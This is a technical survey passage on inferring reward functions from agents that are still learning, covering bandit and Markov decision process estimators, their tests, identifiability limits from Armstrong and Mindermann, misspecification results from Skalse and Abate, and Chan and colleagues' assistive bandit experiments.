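Petriconi and colleagues use two tolerances to define how far a demonstrator may depart from the v-LITE rule. Given the same history, the demonstrator's choice probabilities must always be within ε of v-LITE's, and its internal gaps within ε̃. If 2ε is less than γ, the bound for exact v-LITE demonstrators still holds, with ε in place of η and ε̃ added at the end. Thompson sampling with the same prior has the same internal estimates as v-LITE, so its ε̃ is zero.

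They test Thompson sampling, Maillard sampling and Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, none of which is in the v-LITE class. When the noise variance is 1, Maillard sampling picks each arm with probability proportional to e^(−n × gap²/2), where n is the arm's pull count and the gap is calculated from the averages so far. Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, which Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues designed to fix the Boltzmann rule, adds random noise scaled by 1/√n to each arm's average and picks the arm with the highest total.

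The choice of algorithm matters a good deal. For the earlier example, with 100 pulls of arm 1, 25 pulls of arm 2 and an internal gap of 0.3, the table shows how often each of four demonstrators would pull arm 2 and what gap an observer would infer from the exact probabilities.

| Demonstrator | Chance of pulling arm 2 | Gap inferred with Φ | Gap inferred with Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| v-LITE with Φ | 16% | 0.30 | 0.39 |
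| v-LITE with Ψ | 22% | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Thompson sampling | 9% | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Maillard sampling | 25% | 0.21 | 0.27 |

For Thompson sampling with two arms, an observer who uses Φ always overestimates the internal gap. The v-LITE rule divides the gap by σ₁ + σ₂, while Thompson sampling divides it by √(σ₁² + σ₂²), which is smaller. The overestimate is 34% here and 41% when both arms are equally uncertain, and more data would not correct it. An observer who knew that the demonstrator was a Thompson sampler could use the right formula and make no error.

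In their main test, Petriconi and colleagues use four arms, 2,000 rounds, Ψ as the reference and γ = 0.4. Maillard sampling gives the largest errors, followed by Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration and then Thompson sampling. With Φ as the reference, the errors for Thompson sampling and Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration are visibly smaller. Maillard sampling probably does badly because its probabilities depend on the square of the gap, so it hardly distinguishes between nearly tied arms, and a γ of 0.4 keeps only near-ties. In the two-arm example, a 40% chance of pulling arm 2 corresponds to an internal gap of 0.18 under Maillard sampling, but only 0.06 under Thompson sampling.

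These tests favour the method in two ways. The observer receives the demonstrator's exact probabilities, so the errors come only from using the wrong rule. Petriconi and colleagues also keep only the runs in which 2ε is less than γ, which removes those where the demonstrator differed most from the reference. With eight arms and Φ as the reference, only three of the runs with Maillard sampling met this condition. The averaged errors were very small with eight arms, but Petriconi and colleagues warn that this mainly reflects how few rounds were relevant.

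An observer could not apply this filter outside a simulation, because ε depends on the demonstrator's internal estimates. The observer also could not tell from the probabilities in a single round that it had assumed the wrong rule, since any set of probabilities corresponds to some set of internal gaps under the v-LITE rule. It could only check whether the inferred gaps change over time as averages of rewards should.

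The method does not require knowing which algorithm the demonstrator runs, but it applies only to algorithms that randomise in nearly the same way. The theorem requires ε to be below one quarter. A UCB learner picks one arm with certainty, but when it starts with two equally promising arms, the reference rule gives each a probability of one half, so the learner's ε is at least one half. Successive elimination exceeds the limit for the same reason, so the method covers neither of the algorithms for which Guo and colleagues built their estimators.

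## Learners that update a policy across states

In a bandit problem, pulling an arm changes only what the demonstrator knows. In most tasks an action also changes the agent's situation and therefore its later options, as when a robot steps off a ledge. The standard model of such tasks is a Markov decision process. In each round the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on s and a. Its policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, with a reward k rounds ahead multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is usually slightly below 1.

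When there are several states, an action can be attractive because its own reward is high or because it leads to a state where rewards are high, and the observer has to tell these apart. The agent's final policy often doesn't help much. For example, an expert robot stays away from ledges, so the observer never sees what it would do near one. An agent that is still learning visits more states, and each policy update changes the probabilities of its actions. An observer who knows the update rule can infer the rewards from the sizes of these changes.

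### Soft policy improvement

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, studied a demonstrator that values randomness as well as reward. In each round it gets a bonus of α times the entropy of its policy, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. Let Q(s, a) be the discounted total of rewards and later bonuses that it expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, π₁. Its next policy is

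π₂(a|s) proportional to e^(Q(s, a)/α).

This is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/α, applied to long-run values instead of immediate rewards.

The observer sees both policies and knows α, γ and how actions lead from state to state. The logarithm of π₂ gives Q up to an unknown constant in each state. Removing the part of Q that comes from later rounds leaves an estimate of the immediate reward:

r̄(s, a) = α log π₂(a|s) + αγ × (expected divergence of π₂ from π₁ in the next state).

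The divergence is KL(π₁‖π₂), the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Jacq and colleagues prove that r̄ differs from the true reward only by a shaping term:

r̄(s, a) = r(s, a) + f(s) − γ × (expected f in the next state),

where f is an unknown function of the state. Shaping never changes which policy is best, because its terms cancel along any path except for f in the starting state.

For example, suppose an agent can leave through an exit that pays 0.5, or open a door that pays nothing but leads to a room with two buttons. The good button pays 1, the bad one pays 0, and either ends the episode. The demonstrator starts by choosing at random, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. After one improvement it opens the door 63% of the time and, once inside, presses the good button 88% of the time. The formula then gives these rewards:

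| Action | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leave through the exit | 0.5 | −0.49 |
| Open the door | 0 | −0.04 |
| Press the good button | 1 | −0.06 |
| Press the bad button | 0 | −1.06 |

The inferred difference between the buttons is exactly right. But the inferred reward for opening the door is 0.46 higher than for leaving, although its true reward is 0.5 lower, because the inferred reward includes the room's value at the door and subtracts it inside. The best plan is the same in both columns and beats leaving by 0.4 in each. If somebody removed the buttons, however, an agent trained on the inferred rewards would still open the door and get 0.5 less than it would by leaving. An observer can rule out such errors and recover the reward up to a constant when the true reward depends only on the state and every action has a deterministic result.

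Watching more improvements does not reduce the ambiguity, since shaping leaves every soft improvement unchanged. In principle, the observer could infer the reward after this demonstrator has converged, because π₁ and π₂ are then identical, the divergence is zero, and α log π₂ alone gives the reward up to shaping. The converged demonstrator is still informative because it keeps choosing at random, like the Boltzmann learners in bandits. Watching it learn lets the observer start earlier and see actions that later become rare.

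Jacq and colleagues checked the formula in a small grid world with α = 0.3 and γ = 0.96. They gave the observer two exact policies: a uniformly random one, which scored −19.7, and its first improvement, which scored 0.72. An agent trained on the inferred reward scored 5.68, the highest possible score.

### Gradient steps

Many reinforcement learning programs adjust their policy's parameters slightly, in the direction that raises expected reward fastest, instead of computing a whole new policy from Q. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) bases its reward estimator on this rule.

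They write the reward as a weighted sum of q known features, with unknown weights ω. Let θ_t be the policy's parameters at step t, η_t the learning rate, and G_t a matrix showing how a small change in each parameter would change the expected discounted total of each feature. The demonstrator's step is then

θ_(t+1) − θ_t = η_t × G_t ω.

If the observer knows everything here except ω, least squares finds the weights whose predicted steps are closest to the actual ones:

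ω̂ = [sum of η_t² G_tᵀG_t]⁻¹ × [sum of η_t G_tᵀ(θ_(t+1) − θ_t)].

In the running example with two arms, suppose the demonstrator picks arm 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), starting from p = 0.5. The gradient of its expected reward is the reward gap between the arms times p(1 − p), which is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. With a learning rate of 0.1, θ rises by 0.0125. The observer divides this increase by 0.1 × 0.25 to recover the gap of 0.5.

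After convergence the observer would learn less, because zero weights or any multiple of ω would explain the zero gradient equally well. The observer also cannot determine the scale of the rewards if it does not know the learning rates. In this case, Ramponi and colleagues estimate the rates and the weights in turn, but doubling every weight and halving every rate predicts the same steps. They normalise the weights before measuring the error, so their tests do not check the scale.

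In practice, the observer must estimate G_t from n trajectories (sequences of states and actions) under each policy. For a policy with d parameters and m observed steps, Ramponi and colleagues prove that with high probability the error in ω is at most of order

(M/λ) × √(dq log(2/δ) / n) × (√(log(dq)/m) + √(dq)).

M limits the size of the gradients, λ measures how well they distinguish the features, and δ is the chance of failure. More trajectories reduce the whole bound. For a given M and λ, more learning steps reduce only the first term in the last bracket, because noise in the estimates of G_t biases the fitted weights and averaging over steps does not remove this bias. The bias did little harm in the paper's grid world, which had five areas with weights of −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. The observer recovered the weights after watching several learning steps, with only five trajectories of 20 actions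 per policy.

The problem is harder when the observer sees only trajectories and must also estimate the policy parameters. In the two-armed example, the first step raises p from 50% to only 50.3%, so the observer would need about five million choices from each of the two policies to measure the gap with a standard error of 10%. With a learning rate of 1 instead of 0.1, about 50,000 would be enough. Ramponi and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as 1/√n in this case, but only for a single step, a known learning rate and a policy that adds Gaussian noise to a linear function of the state. Their full method, which also estimates the learning rates, has no guarantee.

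### Demonstrators that broke the assumed rule

Both groups tested their estimators on demonstrators that learned in other ways. Jacq and colleagues reused their grid world but gave the observer only 1,000 state–action pairs after each update. The demonstrators included Q-learning, which revises its estimates of Q after each experience, and a series of random mixtures of the uniform and optimal policies. The scores below are averages over ten runs, and the best possible score is 5.68.

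| Demonstrator's rule | Updates observed | Demonstrator's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random mixtures | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

Jacq and colleagues conclude that their method is "rather agnostic" to the demonstrator's algorithm. The observer fell short of the best score by 1.0 with the right rule and by 2.0 with Q-learning, so the wrong rule lowered the score about as much as the limited data did. The observer also assumed α = 0.7 when the true value was 0.3. This is a mild test because α multiplies the whole formula for r̄, so the error makes every inferred reward 2.3 times too large but leaves their proportions unchanged.

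Ramponi and colleagues later tested Jacq and colleagues' estimator in a grid world of their own. It did not recover the reward of a learner that took gradient steps, and it needed more updates than the gradient-based estimator when the demonstrator used Q-learning or soft value iteration. The gradient-based estimator recovered the weights for all four kinds of demonstrator, including the one that made soft policy improvements. Its task was easier, because it was given the five areas and had to fit only five weights. It also allowed a different learning rate for every step, so each update only had to point roughly in the direction of the gradient.

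The same difference in prior knowledge affects the comparison on simulated robots. Jacq and colleagues watched robots learn with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a gradient-based algorithm that limits the size of each update. They inferred a reward, trained an observer on it, and scaled the true scores so that the first policy they observed had 0 and the last had 1. The observer surpassed the demonstrator with a reaching arm (1.54), a two-legged runner (1.40) and a four-legged walker (1.53). With a one-legged hopper it scored −0.99, far worse than the first policy. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the inferred reward favoured falling because the hopper fell often early in training.

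The gradient-based estimator found a reward that worked on the hopper. Ramponi and colleagues gave it two features that appear in the hopper's actual reward, the distance moved and the squared size of the action, whereas Jacq and colleagues had to learn the reward with a neural network. The estimator's reward also worked on the reaching arm, where the features were less direct, but the observer learned more slowly with it.

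These robot tests and the table above all measure how well an agent performs when trained on the inferred reward. The results are good evidence that the observer identified the goal, but weak evidence about the size of the rewards, because a reward with the wrong scale or some shaping can train an equally good agent.

### Fitting policies to bundles of trajectories

If the demonstrator updates its policy after every action or episode, the observer never gets many trajectories from the same policy. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, therefore group B consecutive trajectories into a bundle and fit one policy to each. They call this bundle behaviour cloning. They assume that the observer sees every state and action, that the learning rate is known and small, and that the demonstrator uses a gradient rule called REINFORCE:

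θ_(t+1) = θ_t + ηγ^t × r × (gradient of log π(a|s)).

The observer then trains a neural network to predict the reward r in each state, so that the predicted updates match the changes from one bundle's fitted policy to the next. The network replaces the hand-chosen features that Ramponi and colleagues used. Ramponi and colleagues estimated the policy parameters from trajectories in all but their first test, although Sivakumar and colleagues say the earlier experiments took these parameters as known and present working with hidden parameters as a second advance.

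As printed, the update rule credits an action only with the reward that immediately follows it, whereas ordinary REINFORCE also credits it with later rewards. If the demonstrator in the experiment used ordinary REINFORCE, the network would have learned a mixture of immediate and later rewards. The formula for training the network also leaves out the learning rate, so the scale of the network's output is arbitrary. Sivakumar and colleagues rescale the output before comparing it with the true reward.

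Their theorem concerns the fitted policies and does not bound the error in the reward. It assumes that consecutive policies differ by at most ε in total variation, and that the policies in a bundle are independent. The expected squared distance between the fitted policy and the first policy in the bundle is then, with high probability, at most

4γ(B − 1)ε/(1 − γ) + 4 log(N/δ)/(BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)²,

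where N is the number of candidate policies and T the number of actions in a trajectory. Larger bundles shrink the middle term, because they contain more data, but increase the other two, because they mix policies that differ more.

The bound is too loose to be useful in the paper's experiment. With B = 15 and γ = 0.999, the first term is about 56,000 × ε. The demonstrator had three actions and 5,000 episodes. Moving from random choice to always picking the best action requires a total change of two thirds, or at least 0.00013 per episode on average. This makes the first term greater than 7, but the squared distance cannot exceed 1. A smaller learning rate would not help much, because the demonstrator would need more episodes to learn and, as in the two-armed example, each step would be harder to see.

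The experiment worked better than the theorem suggests. The demonstrator crossed a 7 × 7 grid towards a goal with a reward of 20, over squares with penalties between 2 and 5. Each trajectory had 15 actions, which gave 333 bundles of 225 state–action pairs. An agent trained on the inferred reward earned 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for one trained on the true reward. The first 50 bundles were enough to recover the rough shape of the reward. The estimates varied most for squares the demonstrator seldom visited, such as the bottom left corner.

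Sivakumar and colleagues also varied the neural network that the observer fitted to the demonstrator's choices. The demonstrator's network had 16 hidden units. The average reward stayed at 57.9 when the observer used 8 or 24 units, but fell to 46.9 with 32 units and to 52.2 with an additional layer. They did not vary the learning rule, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would perform if the demonstrator used Q-learning or were a person.

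### How a decision-maker's beliefs changed

The methods above use changes in a policy to infer the reward. In their work on liver allocation, Hüyük and colleagues study the changes themselves. They use a contextual bandit, in which new patients and organs arrive regardless of earlier decisions, so the observer does not have to separate immediate from later rewards.

The Bayesian method models the decision-maker's belief about the feature weights as Gaussian. The uncertainty in this belief depends only on the cases and decisions, which the observer sees, but its mean depends on the hidden rewards. The algorithm alternates between sampling plausible rewards and beliefs, given its current estimates of the true weights and the decision-maker's initial belief, and adjusting those estimates to fit the samples better. The method that assumes only that beliefs drift smoothly recovers how they changed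 over time but does not estimate the true weights.

Hüyük and colleagues applied the smooth-drift method to the transplant records and compared the results with the history of MELD, a score for the severity of liver disease that doctors began to use in allocation in 2002. Two of the score's main inputs are creatinine, which reflects kidney function, and INR, which measures how slowly blood clots. Without any information about MELD, the method inferred that both features were among the least important in 2000 and became more important afterwards. Their importance fell towards the end of the decade, as more patients received exceptions from the score, and rose again from 2015, when a cap on exceptions was introduced.

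This agreement is good evidence that the method can detect a change in doctors' practice. It is weaker evidence that the doctors were learning, because they may have been following a new rule rather than updating on their patients' outcomes. Bilirubin, a third ingredient of MELD, gained no weight until 2008, and Hüyük and colleagues offer a possible clinical reason. They also warn users to state their hypotheses beforehand rather than look for explanations of whatever trends appear, and this warning also applies to their own explanation for bilirubin.

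Nobody knows the doctors' true beliefs, so Hüyük and colleagues measured accuracy with simulated decision-makers and real patient features. The table gives the total error in the estimated weights, averaged over time. The first column of errors comes from giving every feature the same weight, and the second from a standard IRL method that assumes the decision-maker never changes.

| Simulated decision-maker | Equal weights | No change | Bayes' rule | Smooth drift |
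|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.395 | 0.206 | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| UCB | 0.391 | 0.241 | 0.121 | 0.152 |
| Learns the truth suddenly | 0.238 | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.150 |
| Learns steadily | 0.238 | 0.165 | 0.153 | 0.134 |
| Learns, then partly forgets | 0.238 | 0.154 | 0.147 | 0.140 |

The Bayesian method is the most accurate for the first two decision-makers, which update by Bayes' rule or something close to it. It is hardly better than equal weights for the decision-maker that learns the truth suddenly, and hardly better than assuming no change for the forgetful one. The smooth-drift method is less accurate than the Bayesian method when the decision-maker follows Bayes' rule, but its accuracy drops much less when the decision-maker does not.

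Hüyük and colleagues also compared the Bayesian method's estimates of the true weights with those from a version of Jacq and colleagues' method, which in this setting amounts to assuming that the decision-maker's choices become less random. For the UCB learner, the version of Jacq and colleagues' method had an error of 0.276, compared with 0.148 for the Bayesian method. For the forgetful decision-maker, the errors were almost the same, at 0.250 and 0.246.

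Hüyük and colleagues do not prove that either of their methods is consistent, meaning that its estimates approach the truth as the record grows. Their lemmas show only how to sample the hidden rewards and beliefs. They also do not claim to identify anyone's real intentions. Suffix imitation has a guarantee for contextual bandits, but only for copying the decisions.

The sampling is also slow and assumes an update after every decision. In *IBCB*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2024) adapted the problem to learners that update in batches, as many recommendation systems do. A UCB learner chooses the option with the highest sum of estimated reward and confidence width. They replace the hidden past rewards in this comparison with their expected values, so each choice gives linear inequalities for the true weights. They then look for the smallest weights that satisfy all the inequalities, of which there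 are up to 180,000 in their simulations with 20 batches of 1,000 choices among ten options. Because the expected values leave out chance variation in the rewards, the true weights may not satisfy the inequalities from a choice that followed unusually bad rewards.

For a UCB learner without reward noise, the method took about 7 seconds and matched the learner's final policy on 85.6% of new choices. Hüyük and colleagues' Bayesian method took 86 seconds on a sample of the same data and matched 80.0%. The Bayesian method was at a disadvantage because its assumption about the timing of updates was wrong.

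The results for Thompson sampling are harder to interpret because Xu and colleagues drop the confidence widths from its inequalities. Weights of zero then satisfy every inequality and are the smallest possible, so the method as printed should always return zero. The reported weights presumably depend on the numerical solver. On film ratings from MovieLens, they matched 84.4% of the Thompson sampler's final choices, while the standard IRL method, which ignores learning, matched 87.0%.

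## When the learning algorithm is unknown or wrongly assumed

An algorithm-specific estimator depends on the observer knowing the learning rule, and for many demonstrators nobody has written that rule down. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that an observer cannot infer both the rule and the rewards from the same actions without further assumptions, however many actions are recorded.

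### Planners and rewards

An agent can be modelled as a reward function and a planner. The planner turns rewards into behaviour, including the agent's mistakes and biases. If the demonstrator is learning, the planner is its learning algorithm. The observer looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce the observed behaviour.

Any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. The table gives four explanations of the same UCB record from the running example.

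| Planner | Rewards from arms 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
| UCB: pull the arm with the highest average plus width | 0.75 and 0.25 on average |
| Reversed UCB: pull the arm with the lowest average minus width | −0.75 and −0.25 on average |
| Fixed program: make these choices whatever the rewards are | Anything, such as 0 and 0 |
| Greedy: take the action that pays most in this round | 1 for the arm the demonstrator pulls, 0 for the other |

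Reversed UCB chooses arms to collect as little reward as possible. Negating the rewards cancels this reversal, so reversed UCB on the negated rewards makes the same choices as UCB on the original ones. Under this explanation, arm 2 is the better arm and the demonstrator is avoiding it.

A helper that has to act without knowing which explanation is right can lose a great deal. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the helper does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible. With two arms and rewards between −1 and 1, the helper can do no better than choose at random, which in the worst case loses 1 per round out of a possible 2.

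The usual way to choose between explanations of the same data is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function pair by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour. But a program for the behaviour needs only a few more lines to become the fixed-program or the greedy explanation, so those two are about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing a pair adds only two minus signs, so the observer can't use simplicity even to determine whether the agent likes or dislikes what it gets.

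Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation of human behaviour is more complex than these degenerate ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would pick a wrong answer. They argue that a true account would have to specify the exact size of every human bias, and that people disagree, across cultures and even with their own earlier answers, about which choices are rational. The conjecture matters less for a laboratory program. UCB takes only a few lines of code, so the true pair is about as short as the degenerate ones, and a preference for simplicity can't choose between them.

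### What can break the tie

The observer has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are claims about the planner or the rewards that no amount of observed behaviour could establish. One such assumption is that the agent has low regret on every problem. This is enough to identify the best arm because it excludes reversed UCB, whose regret in the running example would be about 500,000, and the fixed program, whose regret would be as large if arm 2 were the better arm.

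A short list of candidate algorithms lets the observer infer still more about the rewards. Suppose the observer knows that the demonstrator runs either successive elimination or UCB. Successive elimination drops arm 2 permanently, while UCB keeps returning to it, so the observer can identify the algorithm from the order of the choices. But if the list includes UCB with every possible confidence width, the observer again can't determine the scale of the reward gaps.

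Watching the same demonstrator on several problems can also help identify its algorithm. A program that, on each of ten unrelated problems, pulls every arm exactly 5,000 times and then sticks to one is probably running explore-then-commit. But more problems can't rule out a reversed pair, which makes the same predictions as the original on all of them.

To separate those two, the observer needs a reward whose sign and size it knows. Suppose it starts a new run and adds 0.6 to every reward from arm 2. A UCB demonstrator with a gap of 0.5 will now settle on arm 2, but a reversed one will still avoid it. The payments that Zhang and colleagues use to learn a game work in the same way. With people, the test assumes that they want the payment. This is also a normative assumption, but few people would dispute it.

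Another option is to examine how the agent computes its actions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls with a strong hand. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the better hand. Both calculations lead to the same action, but an observer who could read Alice's program, and knew what each variable stood for, would see which one she made. Documentation often gives the meanings of the variables in code, but nobody can yet read a person's reasoning in this way.

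### Which errors are harmless

An observer who can't infer the learning rule may assume an approximate one. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models of behaviour can tolerate. They assume that the demonstrator's policy is fixed and that the observer knows it exactly, so their results apply to a learner only at a single moment or after it has converged. They judge an inferred reward function by whether it ranks all policies in the same order as the true one or, less strictly, has the same optimal policies.

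A wrong value of β in the Boltzmann rule is harmless by both standards. If the demonstrator has β = 2 and the observer assumes β = 1, every inferred gap is twice its true size, but all policies keep their order. The error still matters to an observer who wants the size of the gap. Skalse and Abate prove that, under the Boltzmann model, this is the only error about the choice rule that leaves the order unchanged.

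If only the optimal policies matter, the Boltzmann model is robust to much more misspecification, because it identifies them correctly for any demonstrator that takes the best actions most often. For example, suppose an observer mistakes a UCB learner for a Boltzmann learner with β = 2. UCB pulls arm 2 about 110 times in a million rounds, so the averaging estimator gives a gap of log(999,890/110)/2, or about 4.6. The observer identifies the right arm but overestimates the gap by a factor of nine. After a billion rounds the estimate would be 7.8, because the error grows as UCB pulls arm 2 less and less often.

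The model that assumes optimal choice leaves no room for error. If the demonstrator takes only optimal actions, and takes each of them sometimes, a single pull of arm 2 implies that the arms are tied. An observer using this model would conclude that every arm a learner ever tried was equally good.

Errors about the environment are more dangerous. Suppose an agent can walk straight to a goal for a reward of 0.5, or take a detour that gives a reward of 1 on its first step and 0 on its second. The demonstrator multiplies the second reward by a discount factor of 0.95, but the observer assumes 0.94. From the demonstrator's choice probabilities, the observer infers that the detour is worth 1. Rewards of 1 and 0 fit this value, but so do 95 and −100, because 95 − 0.94 × 100 = 1. If the observer picks the second pair, an agent trained on it with the correct discount factor values the detour at 95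 − 0.95 × 100 = 0, so the error of 0.01 makes it walk straight to the goal instead of taking the detour.

A second paper by Skalse and Abate, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures the damage as a distance between two reward functions, where 0 means that they rank all policies alike, 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated, and 1 means that they rank policies in opposite orders. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about how actions lead from state to state, no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

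These are worst-case results, and they can depend on unusual rewards. The example above needs rewards about a hundred times as large as the differences that matter. If the observer knew that every reward lay between −1 and 1, the wrong discount factor could change the detour's value by at most 0.01. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is still among them. The discounting result also doesn't apply to a plain bandit, because its actions don't lead to different states. It does matter for estimators such as that of Jacq and colleagues, whose formula contains the discount factor.

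The second paper also shows that a small error in the measured policy can cause a large error in the inferred reward. A Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 and a gap of 0.01 between the two arms' rewards picks the better arm 50.25% of the time. If the observer measures 49.9%, it ranks the arms the wrong way round, which is the largest possible error on Skalse and Abate's scale. But anyone who acts on the wrong ranking loses only 0.01 per round, so the error matters less to an observer who cares about lost reward than the theorem suggests.

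### Learning the rule from tasks with known rewards

Skalse and Abate recommend combining IRL with other data. The most useful addition would be the demonstrator's behaviour on tasks whose rewards the observer already knows, since it shows how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions.

In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues trained a neural network on pairs of reward functions and policies, so that it learned to plan as the demonstrators did, biases included. To interpret new behaviour, they searched for the reward function that would make the network produce it. A second version needed no known rewards and started from a planner close to rational. A learned planner could do better than a wrong assumption about the demonstrator's bias, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and these errors outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. The method also works only on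 problems small enough to list every state in a table.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner. One part of the network turns a set of trajectories into a list of numbers that describes the task. Another part uses this list to predict the reward in a given state. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the squared error on states with known rewards, which the demonstrator need not have visited.

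In the running example, the training data would be records from many two-armed problems with known gaps. If the demonstrators were UCB learners, the network would learn to infer a gap of about 0.5 from 110 pulls of the worse arm in a million rounds, without being given the demonstrators' algorithm.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough training data the predictions become Bayes-optimal, meaning no method could do better on average given the same behaviour and mix of tasks. The proof assumes that the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training behaviour, so a network trained on UCB learners would still make wrong predictions about an elimination learner. Even the best possible prediction can be poor. If the demonstrators use explore-then-commit, and half the training problems have a gap of 0.1 and half a gap of 0.5, the network can only predict 0.3 and be wrong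 by 0.2 every time.

In experiments, the method came close to the best possible score on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. It also did well on simulated robot tasks such as reaching for a point or moving an object, and inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. This is good evidence that an observer doesn't need a theory of the demonstrator's mistakes if it has enough labelled examples of them. Such labels are hard to get for people. A laboratory can pay participants for their choices, but the observer must then assume that they explore films at home as they explore paid options in the laboratory.

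### How people explore

Psychologists and neuroscientists have long fitted learning rules to people's choices in bandit experiments. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* describes the basic model, in which each option has a value that starts at 0. After every choice, each option's value moves a fraction α of the way towards β times its reward, which counts as 0 if the person didn't choose that option. The learning rate α sets how quickly the influence of old rewards fades, and β sets how strongly the person responds to a reward. The person then chooses by applying the Boltzmann rule to these values, which already include β.

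With α = 0.2 and β = 3, for example, a first reward of 1 raises an option's value times β from 0 to 0.6. If there are two options, the person then repeats the choice with a probability of 65%, compared with 50% after a reward of 0.

This research solves a different problem from IRL, because the experimenter sees the rewards as well as the choices. This makes the unknowns, which are α, β and the changing values, much easier to estimate. If the rewards were hidden, an observer of 100 choices with rewards of 0 or 1 would have to consider about 10³⁰ possible reward sequences. If the observer didn't know the size of the rewards either, it couldn't separate that size from β, just as with a Boltzmann learner.

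Fitting the model is hard even when the rewards are known, because the search can get stuck at a poor solution. The model assumes that the influence of a past reward shrinks by the same factor in every round. The paper instead requires only that the influence never grows, which removes the false optima where the search could get stuck. In its tests, the new method was about as accurate as the best existing ones and much faster.

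The random choice rule in these models reflects how people behave. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that partly random choice describes people better than strict optimality does, though they stress that people also make systematic mistakes. The bidders in Nisan and Noti's auctions are another example of partly random choice, since they never settled on one bid.

People also differ from one another, so researchers estimate α and β for each participant, and some models allow a different learning rate for each option. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how strongly people discount future rewards vary widely too. An observer who knows how one person learns can't assume that the next person learns the same way, and has little chance of noticing the difference without seeing the rewards.

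### Helping a person who is still learning

A wrong assumption does more damage when the observer acts on it. In the assistive bandit of Chan and colleagues, a person suggests an arm in each round, and a robot decides which arm to pull. The robot tries to maximize the total reward, but it sees only the suggestions, while the person sees the reward.

If the person already knows the arms and merely slips now and then, the robot's task is easy. It can pull whichever arm the person has suggested most often. Suppose the gap is 0.5 and the person suggests the better arm 90% of the time. The robot's total expected loss is then at most

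0.5 / (√0.9 − √0.1)² = 1.25,

however long the game lasts.

The same robot can fail if the person is still learning. Suppose one arm always pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 with probability 0.75 and otherwise nothing. A person who always suggests the arm with the best average so far may have bad luck with the second arm and start suggesting the first. Once the first arm is also the most frequent suggestion, the robot pulls nothing else. The person never finds out that the second arm is better, and the pair loses an average of 0.25 per round forever. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan calls this the main result.

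A person of this kind could also get stuck without the robot, so the theorem shows a failure to help more than a harm. Chan and colleagues also show that a robot can succeed by pulling every arm at scheduled times, which become rarer but never stop, and otherwise following the person's most frequent suggestion. The pair's average loss goes to zero if the person suggests the arm with the best average reward more often than any other. The robot needs to know only that the person's learning rule has this property, not the exact rule.

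To do better, the robot needs suggestions that carry information. The "win-stay" learner, which repeats an arm after a 1 and switches after a 0, reveals every reward, so a robot that knows this rule can play as well as if it saw the rewards itself. Chan and colleagues also prove a general limit. If the robot picks a wrong arm with probability at most f, the person's suggestions must contain at least

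(1 − f) × log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which of the N arms is best. With 1,024 arms and an error rate of 10%, that is 8 bits.

### When the robot assumes the wrong learner

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated people playing 50-round bandit games with four arms and rewards of 0 or 1. They first measured how well an observer could infer the arms' mean rewards from only five choices. For three of the five kinds of learner, an observer that assumed the person already knew the rewards gave the true means a lower probability density after seeing the choices than before. When the observer assumed the correct learning rule, its estimates improved for all five, although the improvement was tiny for Thompson sampling.

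They then trained a separate robot to help each kind of person and tested every robot with every kind of person. One learner uses Thompson sampling and another uses win-stay. The ε-greedy learner picks the arm with the best average 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random. UCL is a noisy variant of UCB that researchers have used as a model of people, and the Gittins learner follows a nearly optimal strategy. The last person in the table knows the rewards but sometimes picks at random. Each number is the change in total reward due to the robot's help.

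| Robot assumes | Actual person: ε-greedy | Win-stay | Thompson | UCL | Gittins | Knows rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 2.13 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 1.76 | −1.09 | 0.24 |
| Win-stay | −0.60 | 3.75 | 0.66 | −1.19 | −0.28 | 1.17 |
| Thompson | −2.18 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2.51 | −0.77 | 1.24 |
| UCL | −2.20 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 2.43 | −0.85 | 1.28 |
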